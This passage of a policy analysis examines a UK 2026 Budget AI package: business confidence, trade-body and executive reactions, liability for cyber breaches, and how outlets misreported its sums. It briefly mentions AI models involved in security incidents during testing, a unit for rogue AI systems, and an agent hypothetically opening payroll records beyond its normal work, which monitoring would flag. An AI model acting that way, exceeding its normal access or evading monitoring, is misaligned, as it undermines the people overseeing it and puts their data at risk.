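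The Treasury had promised that the AI package would give investors and innovators the confidence to build in Britain. The Institute of Directors polled its members just after the Budget and found confidence falling. Xinhua's *British business confidence drops following Budget 2026* (2026) reports the figures as balances, meaning the share of directors expecting an increase minus the share expecting a decrease.

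| Expectation | October, before the Budget | After the Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 28 | 8 |
| Investment | 1 | −9 |
| Employment | 2 | −6 |

The institute's chief economist, Anna Leach, blamed the directors' gloom on the thin margin left in the public finances, which she said made firms fear further tax rises. The directors were judging the whole Budget, so the poll cannot show that the AI money failed to reassure anyone, and they might have been gloomier without it. But if the package raised confidence, the effect was too small to offset the rest of the Budget. The poll may also have missed investors in AI start-ups, who are a small and unusual group.

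### techUK and the other trade bodies

techUK had set out its conditions in June, when it assessed Reeves's package on AI adoption. It called those measures "a starting point rather than the end state" and wrote that their impact would depend on how the government developed, resourced and delivered them. techUK also gave its own industry a task, which was to keep the ambition of that week intact while the government put the plans into practice.

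That was harder than it sounded, because that summer Burnham abolished the department responsible for much of the work. techUK had grouped the June measures under the headings of skills, help for workers changing jobs, support for adoption, assurance, economic research and infrastructure. The October package put new money into several of these areas, but two thirds of the money in the first announcement went to security, which was not one of techUK's headings.

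Judged by techUK's June conditions, the October package does best on resources, because nearly every measure has a stated cost. It does worse on development and delivery, because the regulatory sandbox and the powers of the National Agentic Security Unit are still undecided.

In June, techUK emphasised AI adoption and presented assurance as one way to achieve it, while the Treasury stressed protection from attack in October. techUK represents companies that sell AI products and the checks on them, so more adoption means more sales for its members.

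techUK had been less positive about the previous Budget, in November 2025. It complained of more taxes on business "with limited support", though it found some good news for parts of the sector (techUK, 2025). Praise for the AI measures in Healey's Budget would not have amounted to approval of the Budget as a whole.

Other trade bodies emphasised the issues closest to their members' business. The official magazine of ADS, which represents the aerospace, defence, security and space industries, presented the £700m as money to strengthen cyber security and sovereignty (Chapman, 2026, *UK Budget 2026*). Koopman reported that, two days before the Budget, UKAI, whose members are AI businesses, had pressed for a sovereign strategy.

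### What the executives wanted

Technology executives gave the Budget a mixed reception the next day, according to Callegari's (2026) UKTN article *Autumn Budget 2026*. They liked the commitments on AI and start-ups but complained about gaps in regulation and access to finance. Round-ups like this are a weak guide to industry opinion because companies' press officers send in the comments, often within hours, and the people quoted wanted publicity and had something to sell.

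Nik Kairinos is chief executive of RAIDS AI, which sells software for monitoring AI systems. He called it "encouraging" that the UK had committed "half a billion pounds to AI safety and security", and thought reports of AI breaches over the summer had made governments pay attention.

His figure of half a billion pounds roughly matches the £479m of security measures from both days. But only a third of the £479m, the funding for the AI Security Institute and the agentic unit, is mainly about AI systems behaving badly.

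Kairinos cared most about where the money would go. He wanted clear guidelines for businesses, because firms had introduced AI faster than they had learned to govern it. He wanted firms to keep audit trails, compare an AI system's activity with its normal behaviour, and retain human oversight of autonomous agents.

Comparing activity with a baseline works like a bank's fraud checks. Suppose an agent normally opens 200 invoices a day and never opens staff records. If it opens the payroll database one night, the monitoring software raises an alarm, even if the agent had permission. The method can catch behaviour that nobody thought to forbid, but it also raises false alarms whenever the agent's job changes. The advice is sensible, but RAIDS AI also sells this kind of monitoring. If the government recommended continuous monitoring, the company would gain customers without receiving any of the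 £479m.

Koopman reported that Tarek Nseir, co-founder of the AI consultancy Valliance, also welcomed the focus on safety and warned that businesses needed clearer guidance. His commercial interest is less obvious. Unclear rules bring a consultancy some work interpreting them, but they can also lead clients to postpone the projects that earn most of its fees. That makes his request slightly more persuasive than one from a company whose product the guidance would recommend.

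Ritam Gandhi, director of Studio Graphene, praised the Budget for "backing the entrepreneurs" who would turn AI's opportunities into businesses, and asked the government to keep investing in AI capability. He did not discuss security. His firm designs and builds digital products, often for start-ups, so he has reason to want more start-ups. Of the four executives, he came closest to presenting the spending as support for British companies.

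Most of the measures Gandhi welcomed were outside the AI package. Healey introduced a 10 per cent Founders Relief, but he also halved the limit on an existing tax relief for people who sell their businesses, so some entrepreneurs may lose out. Tech.eu's *From startup nation to scaleup nation* (2026) covers founders' discussions of what would help British firms grow, compete abroad and stay in the country. For a founder deciding whether to move to California, the tax on an eventual sale may well matter more than a £60m addition to a state fund.

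Tony Kounnis, chief executive of Face Int UK, which sells facial recognition, reacted most angrily. He called the technology's absence from the Budget "a glaring oversight" and argued that it already helped police, border officials, care homes and gyms. He contrasted this with the "billions" going into AI. Private investment in AI does run to billions, but that is several times the size of the October package.

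Healey wanted sensitive personal data kept in Britain. Kounnis's stronger point, quoted by Callegari, was that this "must include the biometric data" that facial recognition systems process. A leak of this data does lasting harm because people can't change their faces as they would a stolen password. Kounnis also accepted that many people were understandably worried about how companies capture and store their images, and wanted bolder government plans to build trust.

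A Budget is an unusual place for those plans because rules on who may use facial recognition, and on whom, belong in legislation. The Home Office had begun a consultation on police use in December 2025. Spending public money on the technology before Parliament had settled those rules could easily have reduced trust.

### Who should pay for a cyber breach?

Kairinos and Nseir wanted clearer rules. The closest the government came to addressing this on Budget day was its promise to consult in 2027 on who should have to pay for the damage from cyber breaches and how to deal with insecure technology at source.

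An organisation that suffers an attack currently bears much of the cost. Software contracts usually cap what the supplier owes, often at about the fees the customer has paid. If attackers steal personal data, the data protection regulator can fine the organisation that held it, and the people affected can sue. The company that wrote the faulty software may lose little except its reputation. The government's 2025 code of practice for software suppliers is voluntary.

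This can leave dangerous flaws in place even when they are cheap to repair. If a supplier could remove a flaw for £1m, and each of its 10,000 customers has a 1% chance of losing £50,000 because of it, the expected losses are £5m and the repair is worthwhile. But if contracts shield the supplier from those losses, it saves £1m by doing nothing. Making it liable would give it a reason to repair the flaw once, instead of leaving 10,000 customers to protect themselves.

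Making suppliers pay for breaches is difficult because customers also cause them. A hospital may ignore an update for six months or give every employee an administrator's password, and a supplier that had to pay for such mistakes would charge all its customers more. Small British suppliers might struggle to get insurance, which would favour the large foreign companies that Healey wants the country to rely on less.

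Responsibility is even harder to assign when software is free. October's PHP2Shell attacks exploited flaws in PHP, a free programming language. No supplier had sold it to the governments whose websites went offline, so ministers would have to decide whether the website's operator, its hosting company or nobody was responsible.

AI agents involve more companies, because one may train the model, another may build the agent and a third may use it in its accounts department. If the agent leaks customers' records, each can plausibly blame the others. The consultation could settle how they share the cost. A rule that reduced a firm's liability if it kept proper logs would amount to the guidance Kairinos asked for, because firms would then know which precautions counted.

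He and Nseir wanted businesses to know how to use AI safely before anything went wrong. For now, though, the consultation is about liability rules, which determine who pays afterwards. Many AI failures don't involve a cyber breach, such as when an agent causes a loss by ordering 10,000 chairs instead of ten.

The timing is also poor, because ministers must hold the consultation, respond to it and probably legislate, so new duties are unlikely before 2028. Reeves's AI Growth Lab could help firms with existing rules much sooner, though it began with only legal services.

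British companies that sell abroad may have to adapt earlier. From 9 December 2026, new European Union rules will treat software as a product, so consumers can claim compensation if it is defective, including when its maker fails to supply a needed security update. Businesses can't claim for their own losses under these rules, and those losses are the harder part of the problem that Britain has yet to address.

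### The complaint from a year earlier

TechRepublic's *UK Budget 2025* reported that several cyber security industry leaders sharply criticised Reeves's November 2025 Budget for its lack of measures dedicated to cyber resilience. Dominic Carroll of e2e-assure argued, "If the UK wants growth, it must fund resilience."

Carroll cited the attacks on Jaguar Land Rover and Marks & Spencer earlier that year. The Jaguar Land Rover attack halted car production for weeks, left suppliers without orders and cost the British economy an estimated £1.9bn. He therefore saw cyber attacks as economic events and wanted the government to treat resilience as "economic infrastructure".

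Eleven months later, the Treasury made nearly the same argument when it said that the gains from AI depend on resilience. There is no evidence that officials took the idea from Carroll, and they would have reached it anyway after the breaches of 2026. But part of the industry had wanted resilience presented this way before the Treasury did so.

The amount of money changed too. Stan counted £130m for AI cyber defence in the October announcement, and the government added £64m on Budget day for the agentic unit and public services. Comparing only Budgets slightly favours Healey, because governments also fund security outside them, as Reeves did for the AI Security Institute in the 2025 spending review.

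But Carroll had asked specifically for targeted incentives for round-the-clock threat detection and response, according to TechRepublic. His company sells that service, so he was asking the state to help his customers pay for it. There is still a public case for the incentives, since a parts maker that stops an attack also protects the car factory it supplies.

Healey put most of the new cyber money into government bodies and public services. The £25m challenge fund will support companies that develop security products, but it won't pay for overnight network monitoring at an ordinary manufacturer.

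## How did the press describe the same package?

The first headlines appeared before the Treasury's announcement was online. City AM, a free newspaper for London's financial district, last edited Koopman's report at 4:47 on Friday afternoon and published it at one minute past midnight on Saturday 24 October. The Treasury had evidently given journalists the details early under embargo, on condition that they not publish before a set time. The Cabinet Office published its separate announcement of the biosecurity laboratory at the same minute as City AM's report. Black Country Radio had been carrying Sky News's version for well over an hour when the Treasury posted the full release at six.

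Editors had two announcements to work from and could lead on the whole package or on the laboratory alone. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) covered the package. Stan (2026) covered the laboratory for the technology site The Next Web in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, and followed it two days later with the article on cyber defence. In Turkey, Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* led on AI safety.

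The table shows the sum and purpose each outlet put in its headline or opening sentence. The last column gives the amount the package set aside for that purpose.

| Date | Outlet | Sum | Stated purpose | Money for that purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October | HM Treasury | None | Opportunities "in every postcode", home-grown firms, safety from threats | The whole package |
| 24 October | Reuters | About £600m | Largely defence against AI threats | £415m |
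| 24 October | Sky News, on Black Country Radio | £600m | Defence against AI threats to health and security | £415m |
| 24 October | City AM, by Koopman | Over £600m | Not leaving workers behind | £53m for research, or £101m with training and local partnerships |
| 24 October | The Next Web, by Stan | £100m | A biosecurity laboratory | £100m |
| 24 October | EconoTimes | £415m | Security programmes | £415m |
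| 25 October | Hürriyet Daily News | None | AI safety | £415m at most |
| 26 October | Business Matters, by Ingham | £100m | A biosecurity laboratory | £100m |
| 26 October | The Next Web, by Stan | £130m of over £600m | AI cyber defence | £130m |
| 28 October | City AM, by Koopman | £700m | Boosting British technology firms | £145m to £178m |

No outlet in the table opened with the opportunities "in every postcode" or with the argument that security leads to wider use of AI. This isn't surprising, since a new laboratory or a bank's job cuts give a reporter something more specific to report than a promise to every postcode.

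### How £415m of security spending became £600m

Reuters began its report by describing about £600m of funding as "largely geared towards" defence against health and security threats from AI. Sky News began with almost the same sentence but left out "largely", so it presented the whole £600m as money "to defend the public". Sky's second sentence and its closing list of measures match the Reuters report nearly word for word, so Sky probably worked from that report and lost the qualification in rewriting.

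Security measures came to £415m, so Sky overstated them by £185m, or about 45%. Sky's own list shows the error. It includes £206m for other things: the Sovereign AI Fund, procurement contracts, economic research, a chip academy, a prize and money for regional mayors. (The gap is £206m rather than £185m because the listed measures add up to £621m, not £600m.)

Even £415m is a high figure for spending on threats "from artificial intelligence", as Sky put it, because it includes £165m for biosecurity, which also covers ordinary disease outbreaks. Without the biosecurity money, the figure is £250m.

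Reuters was more careful in its opening sentence than in its headline, which called the whole sum "AI security funding". Many people read only the headline, so they would have got the same impression as Sky's audience. The Treasury made the mistake easier by giving no total and putting its security measures first. But EconoTimes, a minor financial news site, used only the published figures to add up the lines and separate out the security money within three hours of the release going online.

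### City AM's two headlines

Koopman's first headline mentioned Healey's vow to workers and a "£600m Budget package" in the same line. It reported Healey's promise accurately, but a hurried reader could conclude that the £600m was going to workers, when research on jobs accounts for less than a tenth of it. Further down, Koopman wrote that the largest share would go to defences against AI threats.

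The focus on workers made sense for a paper read by many bank employees, two days after Barclays announced 5,000 job cuts. Koopman added the Barclays news and Narayan's warning about the Industrial Revolution to the Treasury's material. The opening summary was less precise. It listed AI infrastructure among the things the money would pay for, although none of the priced measures funds data centres, and it did not mention the biosecurity initiative, which is the largest of those measures.

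Four days later, City AM reported in its headline that Healey was betting £700m on AI "to boost British tech firms". The priced measures added that day came to £64m, all of it for security. The Sovereign AI Fund, the procurement scheme and the Cyber Shield's challenge fund put money most directly into British technology firms, and together they come to £145m. Adding the prize and the chip academy makes £178m, a quarter of the total. Sky's headline was closer to the figures, since security took about two thirds of the first day's money.

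A more charitable reading is that City AM was describing the hope behind the spending rather than its recipients. Security contracts may well help British suppliers too. Koopman's first sentence also named AI safety before technology firms and mentioned the new £40m unit for rogue AI systems, which made it more balanced than the headline.

Koopman also reported that on Budget day the Treasury was still citing the OECD productivity estimate that Reeves had used. The estimate covers AI as a whole, but a reader who sees it in an article about a £700m package could easily mistake it for the return on that £700m.

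### The laboratory as the main story

The biosecurity laboratory accounts for about 16% of the £621m, but it was the easiest part of the package to turn into a story. It is a new institution with a clear purpose and famous partners, and the Cabinet Office had announced it separately. The extra £120m for an existing institute to test more models is a larger sum but makes a less interesting headline.

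Outlets described the companies' contribution of up to £200m differently. Stan reported on the first day that it would come as credits and access to models "rather than cash". Tech.eu's *UK government launches AI Biosecurity Lab to tackle emerging biological threats* (2026) introduced it as "funding" from the government, OpenAI and Anthropic, which treats prepaid use of a product like money that can pay salaries. Moon (2026) avoided this problem in the headline, *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*, by counting only the public money.

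China's state news agency, Xinhua, also reported the laboratory separately from the rest of the package. Zhang (2026), in *英国宣布设立AI生物安全实验室* ("Britain announces an AI biosecurity laboratory"), described the contribution as computing power and other technical resources, and identified OpenAI and Anthropic as American companies. Their nationality matters to the promise of less dependence on other countries, but the Treasury's sentence about the partners left it out, giving a location only for "London-based" Basecamp Research.

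In Business Matters, Ingham attributed most of the claims to the government. Ingham called the laboratory "what the government describes as" a world first and reported the cut in dependence as "according to the Treasury". This is proper reporting, and more cautious than repeating the claims as fact, but readers still have to find out whether the claims are true.

### What reporters added

Reuters ended its list by noting that Anthropic alone had more than $12bn in operating expenses last year. That is about fifteen times the whole package, which helps readers judge how far £120m will go in testing the models that such companies build. Sky News left out the comparison.

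Sky instead mentioned recent fears that AI could wipe out humanity, perhaps by helping someone create a new disease, just before describing the laboratory. The connection is partly fair, because the Cabinet Office itself had warned that AI could make biological harm easier. But the placement makes the laboratory sound like a defence against extinction, when much of its work will be on vaccines and early detection of outbreaks.

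Sky also reported that an OpenAI model had found the flaws in the PHP programming language, and that the National Cyber Security Centre had worked with OpenAI to contain the fallout. Sky presented this as another reason for alarm, but it is just as much an example of what the NERV Centre is supposed to do. The outcome was poor because attackers exploited the flaws before enough websites had fixed them.

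Sky also quoted Ben Spencer, the Conservatives' shadow AI minister, who asked whether the government would rule out aligning with European Union rules if doing so restricted access to American technology for defence and cyber security. Narayan had warned against relying too much on technology from abroad, whereas Spencer was worried about losing access to it. Both concerns are reasonable, since Britain can't yet replace the American models it uses.

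In Sky's report, only Jordan Cummins, a director at the CBI, argued that firms would adopt AI faster when they were confident that it was safe. Hürriyet Daily News gave that argument more prominence than the British outlets did, quoting the Treasury's claim about resilience and economic opportunity in its second paragraph.

Hürriyet then explained that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing, which had put governments under pressure to act. It did not mention that the same two companies were supporting the laboratory. Reuters, Sky and EconoTimes reported the support but not the incidents. None of the four reports told readers that the government was accepting help with one AI risk from companies whose models had just demonstrated another. The government can reasonably accept the help, but the incidents are a reason to ask who will check the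 companies' influence over the laboratory.

### Dates, results and new money

Stan asked the most useful questions about delivery, which were when the cyber tools would be deployed and how much human oversight there would be. The release covered neither, so a reporter could have raised both just by reading it. Reuters, Sky, EconoTimes and Hürriyet gave no delivery date for any measure and did not mention that dates were missing.

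Those four also gave readers no way to judge later whether the spending had worked. On 12 October, Narayan had quoted a suitable measure, the time it takes to fix known weaknesses in government systems. A reporter could have asked whether ministers would publish the same figure for hospitals and water companies once the NERV Centre was running.

Reporters dropped some details when they shortened the Treasury's list. Reuters and Sky reported the AI Economics Institute's £23m without saying it covered three years, while EconoTimes and Stan included the period. But Reuters noted that the National Cyber Security Centre would receive an "unspecified sum" to expand in Manchester, and that the £15m prize would reward AI solutions to public policy problems, starting with healthcare.

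Reuters and Sky also made the National Cyber Shield sound newer than it was by describing it and the NERV Centre together as "new projects". Of the two, the Treasury had called only the NERV Centre "new". It had written that it was "investing £60 million into a National Cyber Shield". The Treasury's wording was accurate, because the Shield had been public since at least July, when CircleID's *UK Unveils AI Cyber Shield to Counter Machine-Speed Digital Threats* described it as a programme that would detect threats, automate responses and protect critical infrastructure.

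The procurement scheme received even less scrutiny. Reuters, Sky and EconoTimes all listed its £60m without mentioning the £100m competition that Healey had launched in August, so their readers had no reason to wonder whether the two sums overlapped. On Budget day, Koopman told readers that much of the £700m had been "trailed" beforehand. This helped them avoid counting the same announcement twice, but it did not show which money was new to the departments receiving it.

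### A month later

By late November, coverage in at least one publication had moved from the size of the cyber programmes to whether they could succeed. In *UK's £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem*, an article for the technology publisher TechTarget, Galbraith (2026) wrote that success would depend on execution as well as technology. Galbraith cited Richard Horne, chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre, who warned that decades of "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations exposed to AI-powered attacks.

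Horne's warning suggests a limit to what the two programmes can do. If the weakness is old equipment that organisations bought cheaply and never replaced, an AI tool can find it quickly, but someone still has to pay to replace it. Divided among Britain's 1.4 million employers, £130m is about £93 each, less than the price of a new office computer. The programmes can help most where a flaw has gone unnoticed and is cheap to repair. For older systems, the hospital, council or company that receives a warning will bear most of the cost of acting on it.
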